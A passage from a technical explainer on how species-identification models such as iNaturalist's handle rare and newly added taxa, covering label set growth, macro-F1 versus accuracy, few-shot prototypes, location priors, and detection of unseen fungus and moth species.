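Even without forgetting, adding a species can change the answers for photographs the system has already identified. Suppose each embedding is a single number, and a photograph gets the name of the species with the closest average. If two known species have averages of 2 and 6, a photograph at 5 gets the name of the second. If the developers add a species with an average of 4.5, the same photograph gets the new name, although the other two averages haven't changed. The new answer is right only if the photograph shows the new species.

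### Why taxa leave the model

Label sets also lose names. The September 2022 model had 5,811 taxa that its predecessor lacked, but it also lacked 1,165 that the predecessor had. iNaturalist's *A new Computer Vision Model including 4,717 new taxa* (2022) explains most of these changes:

| Change | Taxa | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New choice | 4,717 | Batwing coral crab joined two related crabs |
| More precise name | 907 | Razor-billed curassow replaced its genus, *Mitu* |
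| New name for an old entry | 187 | A storm petrel moved to another genus |
| Lost for lack of data | 31 | Encrusting rose sponge |

The first three rows add up to the 5,811 new taxa. Most of the 1,165 lost taxa were entries that a more precise or updated name had replaced. Only 31 dropped out because their data had shrunk. The encrusting rose sponge dropped out because users had re-identified many of its observations as other organisms.

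Losing a name in this way can make the model better. Before the 2021 release, users had corrected so many records of the flesh fly *Sarcophaga carnaria* that too few remained at species level to include it. Two users who work on flies welcomed its removal. One pointed out that removing species this way doesn't fix every bad suggestion. This user estimated that the model was wrong more than nine times out of ten when it suggested the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*. That species stays in the model because it has plenty of correctly named photographs and the threshold doesn't take wrong suggestions into account.

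A model can also lose a species because of a change in classification, regardless of its photographs. iNaturalist excludes hybrids from its model, so the garden strawberry was removed when the site reclassified it from species to hybrid in 2024.

Species splits are a particular risk for fungi. If the slimy waxcap's split into five species left each with 40 confirmed photographs, none would reach iNaturalist's threshold, and the model could no longer name a mushroom it used to name. It could fall back on the genus only if no other species in that genus qualified.

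A species split from another can also enter the model soon after a user requests it. Taxonomists separated the clam *Gafrarium tumidum* from a similar species in 2022, and it entered the model in October 2024, less than two months after a user asked iNaturalist to add it.

### Fifteen thousand taxa a year

The table shows how the server model has grown. Its last column compares the number of taxa with the roughly two million species that scientists have described.

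| Release | Taxa in the model | Compared with two million species |
|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | almost 25,000 | 1.2% |
| 2021 | over 38,000 | 1.9% |
| August 2022 | over 60,000 | 3.0% |
| February 2023 | 71,286 | 3.6% |
| Early 2024 | 83,622 | 4.2% |
| January 2025 | 97,352 | 4.9% |
| January 2026 | 112,613 | 5.6% |
| May 2026 | over 1,300 new taxa, no total given | |
| July 2026 | no total given | |

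From March 2020 to January 2026 the model gained about 87,600 taxa, or 15,000 a year. It gained about 15,100 in the last full year in the table. If that rate continued, the total would have passed 120,000 around July 2026.

At the same pace, the model would need about 125 more years to reach two million taxa. This is only an illustration, because some of the taxa are not species and taxonomists keep describing new species. loarie (2024) explained in *New Computer Vision Model (v2.16) with over 1,000 new species!* that a genus counts as one taxon if the model has no species within it.

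The supply of photographs is a more serious limit. In October 2024 a user counted 490,865 species recorded on iNaturalist, about a quarter of all described species. At the time, the model included 94,758 taxa, so about four out of five recorded species were missing from it. A lower threshold would add many of them at once, each with only a few photographs. The other million and a half described species can't be added at any threshold until somebody photographs them.

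The same release prompted a user to remark on how steady growth still was. Growth has probably not slowed as the common species run out because people upload more and more photographs. Between March 2020 and August 2022, the training set grew by roughly 18 million photographs and 35,000 taxa, or about 500 photographs per added taxon. In March 2024, iNaturalist reported monthly growth of over a million photographs and over a thousand taxa, which is closer to 1,000 photographs per taxon. These figures are rounded, and many of the photographs show species that were already in the model, but the figures suggest that each new taxon now takes more photographs than before and that growth would slow if uploads stopped rising.

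Fungi made up only 4 percent of version 2.13, or 3,530 of its 88,517 taxa. Those fungi come from around the world, while the *FungiTastic* label set has 2,829 species from Denmark alone. If fungi also make up 4 percent of the additions, the model gains about 600 fungal taxa a year. Taxonomists describe 2,000 to 3,000 new fungi each year, so the number of named fungi missing from the model is probably still growing.

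A large photograph database can cover relatively few species. The camera-trap system SpeciesNet was trained on about 30,000 images per species, and iNaturalist's 2022 model on about 500 photographs per taxon.

### What happened to accuracy

Average accuracy appears to have held steady or risen slightly as the list has grown. For each group of organisms, iNaturalist takes 1,000 random Research Grade observations that it did not use in training and checks how often the model's first suggestion matches the community's name. Version 2.13 scored 88.2 percent on average in May 2024, and version 2.16, which covered over 6,000 more taxa, scored 90.7 percent in October. iNaturalist treats differences of up to about two points between models as noise, because a different random choice of training photographs can change the result by almost that much.

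Since 2023, iNaturalist has based its scores on both the image model and a second model that predicts which species to expect at the location of the find. This raises accuracy by up to 20 percent in some groups. The developers train both models on the same list of taxa, so the location model cannot add a name that the image model lacks.

The average barely reflects accuracy on newly added species, because random observations mostly show common ones. In a group with a million Research Grade observations, a species with 60 of them has about a 6 percent chance of appearing at all among the 1,000 test cases. The model could misidentify every new species and the average would hardly change.

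Users who specialise in difficult groups report that the community's names are wrong in 10 to 20 percent of the Research Grade records they have checked. If observers accepted a wrong suggestion and others agreed with it, the test counts the model's answer as correct when it repeats the mistake.

An update can make the identification of individual species much better or worse. In February 2023 one user was pleased that the earthworm *Lumbricus rubellus* had been added to the model, which until then had automatically identified worms as *Lumbricus terrestris*. After version 2.13, another user noticed that the model was suddenly misidentifying many hard clams on the American east coast as a different clam.

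Most people would hardly notice the extra taxa, because the earlier models already covered most of what they photograph. A user calculated that the 2021 model covered only 36 percent of Russia's plant species but 94.5 percent of the plant observations from Russia. Adding the other 64 percent of species could therefore have raised the share of observations covered by at most 5.5 percentage points. In most regions of European Russia, the model covered 99 percent of observations.

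### What decides which species come next

Species enter the model in the order people photograph and identify them. iNaturalist reports that its models cover North America and Europe much better than South America or Africa because of where its users are. One iNaturalist user found that, of the 401 plants new to the February 2023 model, 148 had been recorded in North America, 82 in South America and 81 in Europe, with some counted on more than one continent. South America has many times more plant species than Europe, so coverage of its plants was falling further behind.

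How easy an organism is to photograph also matters. Most additions are plants and insects. The user who counted the plants argued that they suit photography unusually well because they stay still, display their flowers, and are easy to find again. By the same reasoning, a mushroom that lasts three days is at a disadvantage, and a truffle, which grows underground, is at a greater one.

The timing of an export can also delay a species' inclusion. The export for the early 2024 model took place on 26 November 2023, during the Great Southern Bioblitz, a four-day event in which people across the Southern Hemisphere record as many species as they can. Many of the southern African finds were not identified until the following week, too late for that model.

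A photograph is of little use without a reliable name, and too few people can identify species in difficult groups. In December 2025 iNaturalist started a month-long "ID-a-thon" to recruit more identifiers. According to a user who corrects names on the site, if an observer accepts a wrong suggestion and never returns, three other users have to disagree before the community's name changes. The site may not have three people who can recognise an obscure mushroom.

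The model's own suggestions make this worse. When a species is missing from the model, observers tend to accept the name of its nearest lookalike, so the missing species seems rarer than it is and stays below the threshold. The succulent *Crassula colligata* entered the model in September 2022, after one user spent a good amount of time separating its observations from those of a similar plant already in the model. Without such sorting, a species could have hundreds of photographs on the site and still not qualify.

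### How to redirect the growth

Volunteers can help a species enter a database sooner by looking for it. If a mushroom accounts for one in 15,000 finds and people photograph whatever they come across, it will take about 900,000 finds to collect 60 observations of it. Someone who knows its host tree and season might collect them in a few weekends. iNaturalist users already do this on a small scale. In spring 2024, one user posted several observations of a favourite grass, *Sphenopholis interrupta*, hoping to get it onto the model's species list, and that summer's model included it.

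In the Danish data from *FungiTastic*, 2,427 species had fewer than five finds at the end of 2021. Bringing each of them up to iNaturalist's threshold of 60 would take about 141,000 more finds. At the pace of 2022 and 2023, volunteers would need nearly three years to photograph that many, even if they photographed nothing else. Bringing each species up to five finds would take fewer than 8,000 more. For the rarest mushrooms, better methods for learning from a few photographs are therefore more realistic than reaching 60 finds.

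Targeted photographs also need variety. Sixty pictures of a mushroom species from one patch of wood show the same moss in the same light, and a network may learn to recognise the moss instead of the mushroom. It is better to photograph young and old specimens at several sites and to include the gills and the base of the stem.

DNA sequencing can help record species that have no formal name yet. In December 2025 iNaturalist began a pilot with provisional taxa in the webcap family, which includes deadly species. A provisional taxon gets a label such as *Calonarius* sp. 'CA03' and needs at least one observation backed by a DNA sequence. Users can then apply the label to other finds like any ordinary name. Under such a scheme, users could label photographs of the unnamed webcap from Funen for years before anyone formally described it. The announcement by loarie leaves open whether these taxa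 will enter the recognition model. Users may also mislabel lookalikes, since the rules require DNA only for creating the taxon.

Museums have millions of specimens, often of species that hardly anyone photographs alive. Porto (2026), in *BioCosmos*, presents a butterfly portal with more than 600,000 specimen images from museums around the world. These images can fill gaps for insects, but the collections also have a regional bias, because museums in the Global North have digitised far more specimens. Pinned insects also look different from live ones, and iNaturalist's staff caution that what a model learns from them may not carry over to phone pictures taken outdoors. The problem is probably worse for mushrooms, which shrivel and lose their colour when dried.

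Experts could also review the photographs that the model classifies with the lowest confidence, since these seem the most likely to show something new. The available evidence comes from a different task, estimating occupancy, which is the share of sites where a species is present. Tabak (2026), in *Which camera-trap images to review?*, compared several ways of choosing images for human review in four camera-trap surveys from the United States, South Africa and Malawi. Reviewing the lowest-confidence images first did little better than choosing at random.

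A different procedure worked much better. Reviewers first checked two events (animal visits or other triggers) from every camera. They then confirmed the model's most confident suggestion for each species at each site each week, and Tabak retrained a model of the local species after each round. After reviewers had checked 15 to 27 percent of the images, the estimates differed from those of a full review by an average of 0.04 or less on a scale from 0 to 1. With a random quarter of the images, the difference was 0.16 to 0.24.

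Tabak did not measure how many new species each method would add to a database, so reviewing uncertain finds first may still be useful for that. But SpeciesNet's suggestions alone missed the Canada lynx, while the procedure that began with a few images from every camera estimated its occupancy well. A classifier can be confident about a species it was not trained on, so a mushroom app that sent only uncertain finds to experts would overlook some of the species missing from its database. The app should also send experts a random sample of the finds it classifies with high confidence.

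## How well are species with few photographs recognised?

A system can have a species among its labels and still rarely identify it correctly. Picek and colleagues trained ordinary classifiers on *FungiTastic* using small images (224 by 224 pixels). The best one named 70.2 percent of the test photographs correctly, but its macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives every species equal weight, was only 39.8 percent. Every species in that test had at least five finds in the training data. For species with one to four finds, their best method was right 21.8 percent of the time.

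### How a good average hides poor results

Top-1 accuracy is the share of photographs for which the system's highest-ranked name is correct, so it mostly reflects the common species.

Macro-F1 starts from two figures for each species. Recall is the share of the species' photographs that receive its name. Precision is the share of photographs receiving that name that really show the species. The F1 score combines them:

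F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the plain average of these scores over all species. In the following invented example, an app identifies 100 photographs of three similar white mushrooms.

| Species | Photographs | Correctly named | Times the app gave this name | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field mushroom | 90 | 88 | 95 | 92.6% | 97.8% | 95.1% |
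| Horse mushroom | 6 | 3 | 5 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 54.5% |
| Yellow stainer | 4 | 0 | 0 | none | 0% | 0% |

The app is right 91 times out of 100, so its top-1 accuracy is 91 percent. Its macro-F1 is (95.1 + 54.5 + 0) / 3, or about 50 percent. The accuracy alone does not show that the app never recognises the poisonous yellow stainer.

Better networks improve both accuracy and macro-F1, but the gap between the two remains. Picek and colleagues compared eight networks at two image sizes. The best one reached 75.3 percent accuracy and 44.5 percent macro-F1 with the larger images, which were 384 by 384 pixels. Macro-F1 was about 30 percentage points lower than accuracy for all eight networks at both sizes.

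### Why a few photographs are not enough

A few photographs show only a small part of the variation within a species. Liu and Burghardt (2026), in *Benchmarking NACTI Species Recognition in Long-Tailed Regimes*, show that a network trained on so few can recognise the species poorly even when its test results look excellent. They trained classifiers on NACTI, a collection of 3.7 million North American camera-trap images in 48 animal classes. More than half of the images show domestic cows. Their best model was 99.40 percent accurate on a random tenth of the images they used, and 99.22 percent accurate on the less common classes.

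These scores overstate how well the model would do on new cameras. A camera trap often takes several pictures in quick succession, so a random split puts nearly identical images into both the training data and the test data. Liu and Burghardt therefore also tested the model on a separate collection, ENA, with nine of the same kinds of animal. Accuracy fell to 52.55 percent. The model recognised 88 percent of the coyotes and 22 percent of the striped skunks, but none of the 427 wild turkeys or 63 horses.

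Horses and turkeys had few training images. Many horses in the training images were blurred or partly hidden, while the new pictures included infrared night shots and horses cut off by the edge of the frame. The model misclassified 28 horses as cows and 19 as red deer. It labelled 193 turkeys "unidentified bird", and this counted as an error in the test even though turkeys are birds.

The cows also illustrate a bias towards common species. Suppose a training set has 900 photographs of one mushroom and 100 of a lookalike, and some of the pictures don't show the difference. For those pictures, the network scores best in training if it gives the common species 90 percent and the rare one 10 percent, since that is how often each label is correct. It then always ranks the common species first for an unclear picture, even when the picture shows the rare one.

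If nine out of ten such mushrooms in the wood also belong to the common species, this bias makes the app more accurate on average. It is harmful if a species is more common in the training photographs than in nature, or if missing the rare species would have especially serious consequences.

### Giving rare species more weight

Developers can counter the bias by using rare species' photographs more often during training, or by limiting the number from common species. Liu and Burghardt used at most 100,000 images per class, which reduced the cows' share considerably. But repeating the same three photographs adds no variety, and the network may memorise them.

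Another option is to change the loss, the measure of error that the network is trained to reduce. A weighted loss counts mistakes on rare species more heavily. Focal loss gives less weight to photographs that the network already recognises with high confidence. A margin loss lowers the correct species' score during training, and lowers it more for rare species, so that the network has to separate them more clearly from the others.

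A method called balanced softmax builds the number of training photographs into the probabilities. Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, recommend it for camera traps. If species i has the score sᵢ and mᵢ training photographs, its probability during training is

pᵢ = mᵢ exp(sᵢ) / (m₁ exp(s₁) + m₂ exp(s₂) + … + mₙ exp(sₙ))

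In the example of the two mushrooms, equal scores now give 90 and 10 percent during training, because the calculation includes the counts of 900 and 100. Training therefore does not push down the rare species' score on unclear pictures. The app leaves out the counts, so the same scores give 50 percent each and a small visible difference can decide the answer.

These methods help only somewhat. On the ENA pictures, replacing an ordinary loss with the margin loss raised accuracy from 48.3 to 52.6 percent. A simpler change, reducing the size of the weight adjustments whenever progress stalled, had a larger effect and had already raised the ordinary loss's accuracy from 38.3 to 48.3 percent. Horses and turkeys were still recognised poorly with every combination that Liu and Burghardt tried.

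Favouring rare species can also make common ones harder to recognise. Liu and Burghardt tested their models on camera-trap images from Missouri, in which red deer and wild boar, both common in the training data, are prominent. Without the stepwise reduction in adjustments, the model trained with the ordinary loss scored 33.5 percent, compared with 24.5 percent for the weighted loss and 15.5 percent for focal loss. They blame the special treatment of rare classes in general, but the harm seems to depend on the method, because the margin loss scored 39.0 percent, higher than the ordinary loss.

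Jeon and colleagues found that balanced softmax worked well only when they kept a network's original weights fixed and trained a small set of added ones. They adapted BioCLIP 2, a network pretrained on images of organisms, to individual camera traps. Across 20 cameras, ordinary training of all the weights gave an average accuracy of 85.9 percent, with every species counting equally. Using balanced softmax lowered this to 85.1 percent. Training only the added weights gave 86.0 percent without balanced softmax and 90.3 percent with it. One plausible reason is that a few pictures of a rare animal are enough to adjust a small number of weights, but training all the weights on them can damage what a large network has already learned.

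### Learning from one to four finds

When species have only a few photographs, systems often choose the one with the nearest average embedding, also called its prototype. For k photographs with embeddings e₁ to eₖ, this is

prototype = (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₖ) / k

The nearest prototype is usually the one whose direction is most similar to that of the new image's embedding. No species has its own weights that could overfit to three pictures, but the network must already place photographs of the same species close together.

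Picek and colleagues tested this on the 2,427 Danish species with one to four training finds, using three pretrained networks. CLIP learned from general images with captions, and DINOv2 from general images without labels. BioCLIP is a version of CLIP trained further on images of organisms. The table compares identifying species by the nearest prototype with identifying them by the single nearest training photograph.

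| Network | Nearest photograph | Nearest prototype |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 6.1% | 7.2% |
| DINOv2 | 17.4% | 17.9% |
| BioCLIP | 18.8% | 21.8% |

Random guessing would be right about 0.04 percent of the time, so even CLIP's embeddings contain useful information. BioCLIP's prototypes were three times as accurate as CLIP's, which shows how much specialist pretraining can help. Ordinary classifiers trained on the same few photographs scored between 11.0 and 19.5 percent. Picek and colleagues' figures show that only BioCLIP's prototypes beat the best of these classifiers, although the researchers write that CLIP and DINOv2 embeddings did.

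Accuracy rises steeply with each additional find. Janouskova, Matas and Picek (2025), in *Overview of FungiCLEF 2025*, give the BioCLIP results by the number of training finds per species:

| Training finds | Nearest photograph | Nearest prototype |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| 2 | 21.3% | 23.5% |
| 3 | 30.0% | 32.9% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 40.3% |

Some of this increase may be because species with four finds are easier to recognise anyway. Still, a second find seems to improve recognition a great deal, and most of these species have only one.

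### The 2025 competition on rare fungi

FungiCLEF is a fungus recognition competition in the yearly LifeCLEF series. In 2025 it was devoted to these 2,427 species. Entrants received 7,819 training photographs from 4,293 finds, with information such as date, place and habitat, and a validation set of 1,099 finds for checking their systems. The final test consisted of 999 finds of 567 species.

For each find, a system had to return a ranked list of species. The organisers scored these lists by Recall@5, the share of finds for which the correct species is among the first five names. If the correct species for four finds are ranked 1st, 3rd, 5th and 8th, Recall@5 is 75 percent, while top-1 accuracy is 25 percent.

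The competition's organisers at LifeCLEF estimate that rare or poorly recorded species make up about 20 percent of finds. But the 2,427 species in the competition account for only 6,391 of the 349,307 finds in *FungiTastic*, or less than 2 percent. The 20 percent estimate presumably uses a broader definition of rarity.

Of the 74 teams, 53 beat both of the organisers' baselines. The better baseline, BioCLIP with prototypes, scored 26.7 percent on the part of the test that decided the ranking. The winner, Etheredge, scored 78.9 percent and the runner-up 78.1 percent, both using only the photographs.

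Etheredge made ten altered versions of each photograph by cropping, flipping and rotating it. Four pretrained networks turned each version into embeddings, which the system joined into one long list. A small additional network, trained on the competition's photographs, converted these lists into new embeddings that separated the species better. The system averaged these new embeddings to get one prototype per species and one embedding per test find. The final ranking combined the results of five such systems.

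Etheredge also tested the system on the validation finds with parts removed. A single complete system scored 63.5 percent. It scored 54.6 percent without the small additional network, 59.8 percent with the best single pretrained network instead of four, and 36.4 percent without altered photographs. Adding a single alteration, such as one rotation, raised that last score to between 61 and 63 percent. If the benefit came from greater variety, ten alterations should have helped much more than one, so it is unclear why altered photographs have such a large effect.

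The winning margin of 52 points over the baseline overstates the progress, because the baseline was weak. Picek and colleagues had reached 32.6 percent with BioCLIP prototypes, counting only the first three names. *Improving Fungi Prototype Representations for Few-Shot Classification* reports 54.7 percent with the same network and simple averaging. That team also included the validation photographs in its averages, but Janouskova and colleagues attribute only about three points to this step in the team's tests.

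The same team found that BioCLIP outperformed a larger network pretrained on general images, which scored 49.3 percent. But specialist pretraining on organisms was not essential. The runner-up built on DINOv2, and in Etheredge's tests the larger version of DINOv2 on its own did slightly better than a network trained on *FungiTastic*.

The task would be harder for a real app than it was in the competition. The candidate list contained only rare species, so a system could not mistake a rare mushroom for a common lookalike. Every test find also belonged to a species on the list. A user who receives five names still has to choose between them, which is easier for a mycologist than for a beginner. One team's system always misidentified a small group of species, and most of its errors were between members of the same genus or family.

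There is no newer edition to compare with these results. CLEF, the organisation behind the series, lists five LifeCLEF tasks for 2026, and none covers fungi. The plant task uses the most direct remedy for a lack of photographs, which is to add some from another source. According to *Multi-Scale ViT Inference with Habitat-Fit Priors and kNN Retrieval* (2026), its training set has 1.4 million images of 7,806 species from south-western Europe. For species with too few images, the set includes some with trusted labels from the Global Biodiversity Information Facility. This can't help with fungi that hardly anyone has photographed.

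### What a longer list costs

Adding a species to the label set can make the system misidentify species it previously recognised. Suppose an app's users photograph 1,000 mushrooms, of which 50 belong to a common species and one to a rare lookalike that the app cannot name. If the developers add the rare species and the app recognises it 40 percent of the time, the app gains an average of 0.4 correct answers per 1,000 finds. But if it also starts giving the new name to 2 percent of the common species' photographs, which it used to name correctly, it loses one correct answer per 1,000.

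Overall accuracy therefore falls slightly, and when the app gives the new name, it is right only 0.4 times out of 1.4, or 29 percent of the time. Adding the species raises overall accuracy only if the app mistakes fewer than 0.8 percent of the common species' photographs for the new one. Developers may still want to add the species if it is deadly and the common one is edible, since a false alarm only leads someone to discard something edible.

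Jeon and colleagues directly measured the effect of giving the model a longer list of possible species. Their StreamTrap collection has images from 546 camera traps. In most tests, the model chose only among the species known from each site. For ten randomly chosen cameras, they also tested it with all 1,096 names in the collection. In a separate test, they kept the short list but included pictures of locally rare species, meaning those with fewer than ten images in about a month. The table gives average accuracy, with every species counting equally.

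| Version of BioCLIP 2 | Site's own list | All 1,096 names | Site's own list, rare species included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not trained on the site's images | 82.5% | 37.8% | 73.1% |
| Trained on earlier images from the site | 83.7% | 76.7% | 73.4% |
| Trained on images from the whole period | 88.3% | 86.1% | 66.8% |

The longer list cut the untrained model's accuracy by more than half, although the pictures showed the same animals. Training on the site's images recovered most of the loss, probably because the model learned which names to expect at the site as well as what the animals look like there.

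The model version with the most training was the most accurate on common species but the least accurate when the test included rare ones. Jeon and colleagues suspect that it had adapted too closely to the common animals. An ecologist who chose a model by its accuracy on a site's usual animals might therefore pick the one most likely to miss a rare species.

### Place, season and habitat

Information about a find can reduce the confusion without removing any names from the label set. In the *FungiTastic* test on six genera with many lookalikes, adding habitat, month and substrate (the material the mushroom grows on) raised macro-F1 by 7.5 percentage points. This was about twice the gain in accuracy, so less common species probably benefited most. Habitat was the most useful single detail, raising macro-F1 by 4.0 points by itself, compared with 2.3 for substrate and 1.1 for month.

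A common way to use place and season is to multiply each species' probability from the photograph by its expected share of finds at that place and time. This expected share, set before looking at the photograph, is called a prior. Suppose a model that treats all species as equally common gives 60 percent to species A and 40 percent to species B. In this area and month, A accounts for 1 percent of finds and B for 9 percent. The products are 60 × 1 = 60 and 40 × 9 = 360, so B's probability rises to 360 / (60 + 360), or 86 percent.

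Multiplying each species' photograph score by its expected local share works well if the local records are good, but it can hide a species that is outside its known range. Suppose the photograph scores are 95 percent for species A and 5 percent for species B, but nobody has recorded A in the area. A's expected share is then zero, so its product is also zero and the app will answer B.

Developers can avoid the zero by giving every species a small minimum share, but the result depends heavily on the value they choose. In this example, A's probability is only 2 percent with a minimum of 0.01 percent, but 68 percent with a minimum of 1 percent. A high minimum keeps unexpected species as candidates, but it also keeps many of the lookalikes that the prior was supposed to exclude.

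Local mushroom records are often too incomplete for a filter that excludes every species not yet recorded in an area. In an average Danish square, a filter based on the species known before the Atlas began would have excluded 43 percent of those known five years later. In Poland, such a filter would have excluded the American bolete *Aureoboletus projectellus* when it first arrived, which is when a correct identification would have been most informative.

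Habitat and season are also hard to use for the rarest species. In the 2025 competition, one team gained 7.5 percentage points in top-1 accuracy from ecological information, while another gained nothing. Etheredge left such information out after unpromising first experiments. A species with a single find has only one recorded habitat and one recorded month, which is little evidence of where and when else it might grow. Mycologists may know more about its host tree and season from field guides and dried collections, and developers could use that knowledge instead of the few photographed finds.

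## Can a system tell that a species is missing from its database?

A recognition system can detect some unseen species, but it often misses those that resemble a species in its label set. In Picek and colleagues' tests on Danish fungi, the detector with the best overall score caught about 28 percent of the photographs of unseen species at a setting that wrongly flagged 5 percent of the photographs of known species. Detectors for moths have recently done much better, partly because their developers could train them with photographs of thousands of related species.

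Researchers call the combined task of naming known species and flagging unseen ones open-set recognition.

### How detectors score a photograph

A detector computes a novelty score for each photograph and flags any that score above a threshold. Many detectors need no extra training because they use numbers the classifier has already computed.

The simplest detector uses the highest softmax probability, on the assumption that the classifier is less sure about a species it has never seen:

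novelty = 1 − max(p₁, …, pₙ)

But a photograph that resembles none of the known species can still get a high probability. Two other methods avoid this problem by using the scores before softmax. The maximum logit method takes the highest score and reverses its sign, so that a larger number means a less familiar photograph:

novelty = −max(s₁, …, sₙ)

The energy method combines the scores of all species, using the same sum that softmax divides by:

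novelty = −log(exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ))

The table applies all three methods to the invented app that knows only the field mushroom, the chanterelle and the penny bun.

| Photograph | Scores | Softmax novelty | Maximum logit novelty | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear picture of a field mushroom | 4, 1, 0 | 0.06 | −4 | −4.1 |
| Resembles none of the three | −6, −9, −10 | 0.06 | 6 | 5.9 |
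| Resembles two of them equally | 4, 4, 0 | 0.50 | −4 | −4.7 |

The softmax method misses the second photograph because the gaps between the photograph's scores are the same as for the clear field mushroom. The other two methods detect the second photograph but miss the third, which even has a lower energy than the field mushroom. Which method works best therefore depends on whether unseen species get low scores for every name or high scores for several.

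Other detectors use the embedding. If e is the embedding of the new photograph and mᵢ is the average embedding of species i, the distance to the nearest average is

novelty = min(‖e − m₁‖, …, ‖e − mₙ‖)

Lang, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *From Coarse to Fine-Grained Open-Set Recognition*, instead tested the distance to the single nearest training photograph. This should suit a mushroom whose young and old forms look different, since the average of the two may resemble neither. However, one mislabelled training photograph can make an unseen species look familiar.

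Developers can also change the training itself. They collect photographs of auxiliary species, which are not in the label set, and train the network not to give them a confident name. One common version adds a penalty to the loss:

total loss = loss on known species + λ × penalty

penalty = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n

Here p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities that the network gives the known species for an auxiliary photograph, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty is smallest when every known species gets the same probability. With three species it is then 1.10, compared with 2.40 if the probabilities are 93.6, 4.7 and 1.7 percent, as for the clear field mushroom. The penalty is meant to make the network also spread its probabilities more evenly for species that were in neither the label set nor the auxiliary set.

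### How to measure a detector

The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a random photograph of an unseen species gets a higher novelty score than a random photograph of a known one. Suppose four photographs of known species have novelty scores of 1, 2, 4 and 6, and two photographs of unseen species have scores of 3 and 7. Pairing each unseen species photograph with each known one gives eight pairs. The 3 is higher than two of the known scores and the 7 is higher than all four, so the unseen species scores higher in six of the eight pairs, and the AUROC is 75 percent. Guessing would give 50 percent.

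AUROC summarises all possible thresholds, but an app has to choose one. A second measure uses the threshold at which 95 percent of the photographs of known species pass, and gives the share of unseen-species photographs that the detector flags. It is called the true negative rate (TNR) at a true positive rate (TPR) of 95 percent, where known species are the positive class, as in the supplement to *From Coarse to Fine-Grained Open-Set Recognition* (2024).

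Picek and colleagues report both measures for *FungiTastic*. They compared BEiT, their best ordinary classifier, with a simple classifier built on the general-purpose network DINOv2.

| Network | Method | AUROC | TNR at 95% TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEiT | Maximum logit | 83.9% | 27.7% |
| BEiT | Softmax probability | 79.8% | 25.3% |
| BEiT | Nearest average | 73.9% | 23.2% |
| DINOv2 | Maximum logit | 74.5% | 36.9% |
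| DINOv2 | Softmax probability | 82.4% | 32.5% |
| DINOv2 | Nearest average | 69.2% | 12.1% |

Which detector is best depends on the measure. DINOv2 with maximum logit detects the most unseen species at the 95 percent setting, although its AUROC is more than nine points below the best, so it must do much worse than BEiT at other thresholds. A developer who has decided how many false alarms are acceptable should compare detectors at that false-alarm rate.

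### What the fungus scores mean for 1,000 photographs

Suppose users submit 1,000 photographs, of which 50 show unseen species. The BEiT detector with the best AUROC would catch 27.7 percent of the 50, or about 14, and miss 36. It would also wrongly flag 5 percent of the 950 photographs of known species, or about 48, so fewer than one in four of its flags would be right.

This calculation assumes that known species are the positive class. Picek and colleagues don't specify this in their appendix, but it is the usual convention, and two of their three methods give higher scores to familiar photographs. If unseen species were the positive class, the detector would catch about 48 of the 50 but raise about 687 false alarms, so it would be of little use either way.

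The 50 photographs in the example are close to the real share. In the 2023 test data, unseen species account for 5.9 percent of photographs but only 3.4 percent of finds. Volunteers uploaded an average of 3.4 photographs per find of an unseen species and 1.9 per find of a known one, perhaps because they document a mushroom more thoroughly when they don't recognise it.

The next table changes the number of unseen-species photographs and keeps the detector the same.

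| Unseen species among 1,000 photographs | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Flags that are right | Unseen species among unflagged photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 7 | 50 | 5% | 0.8% |
| 50 | 14 | 36 | 48 | 23% | 3.9% |
| 200 | 55 | 145 | 40 | 58% | 16% |
| 500 | 139 | 361 | 25 | 85% | 43% |

When unseen species are scarce, nearly all of the detector's flags are false alarms, and users may learn to ignore them. Most flags are right when unseen species are common, but the detector misses so many of these species that users can't trust an unflagged answer. With 50 photographs of unseen species, the detector lowers their share of accepted answers only from 5 percent to 3.9 percent.

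Some of the 48 false alarms would prevent a wrong answer, even though the species is in the label set. BEiT names about 75 percent of photographs of known species correctly, so it would misname around 235 of the 950. Unclear photographs are more likely both to be misnamed and to have a high novelty score.

### Why close relatives are the hardest to notice

Lang and colleagues measured how detection depends on how closely an unseen species is related to the known ones. They used iNaturalist photographs to train networks on 745 bird species and, separately, on 1,501 insect species. They tested the networks on unseen species at seven taxonomic distances. The closest belonged to the same genus as a known species, and the most distant were plants and fungi.

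With the maximum logit method, the AUROC for an unseen species in a known genus was 68.0 percent for birds and 75.3 percent for insects. Detection generally became easier when the unseen species was more distantly related to the known ones. However, plants and fungi were harder to tell from the known animals than more closely related organisms were. Lang and colleagues suggest that this is because plants often appear in the background of the training photographs, so they resemble what the network was trained on.

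The problem with close relatives has been called the "familiarity trap". A network learns features that distinguish the species in its label set from each other. A photograph of a car has few of these features, so its scores for all the known species are likely to be low. An unseen species in a known genus may have nearly all of these features, and can differ from the known species in a feature that the network never had to learn.

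The destroying angel has a sac at the base of its stem. If an app is trained only on the field mushroom, the chanterelle and the penny bun, none of which has such a sac, training never rewards the network for detecting one. The destroying angel's white cap and the ring on its stem may then be enough to produce a high score for field mushroom. A mycologist would see from the sac that the mushroom is not one of the three species, but the sac may hardly change the network's output.

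Requiring high confidence would not solve this. The supplement shows eight of the most misleading bird photographs, in which the network mistook an unseen species for a known relative with confidence ranging from 0.63 to 1.00.

Lang and colleagues tried to reduce the problem by penalising the network when its embeddings made it easy to predict an organism's genus, family or order. This should make the network rely more on features specific to one species. The AUROC for unseen species in a known genus rose only from 68.0 to 69.9 percent for birds and from 75.3 to 76.6 percent for insects, and detection of distant organisms got worse.

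Taxonomic distance is only a rough guide to visual similarity. The destroying angel and the field mushroom belong to different families, but beginners confuse them. The unseen species that are hardest for an app to detect are those that look like a known species in its users' photographs.

### Thirty-eight methods tested on moths

Chen and colleagues built *Open-Insect* to test detectors on organisms for which missing species are a common problem. It covers moths in north-eastern North America, Western Europe and Central America, with a separate label set for each region. They tested 38 methods, including two of their own, on three kinds of unseen species:

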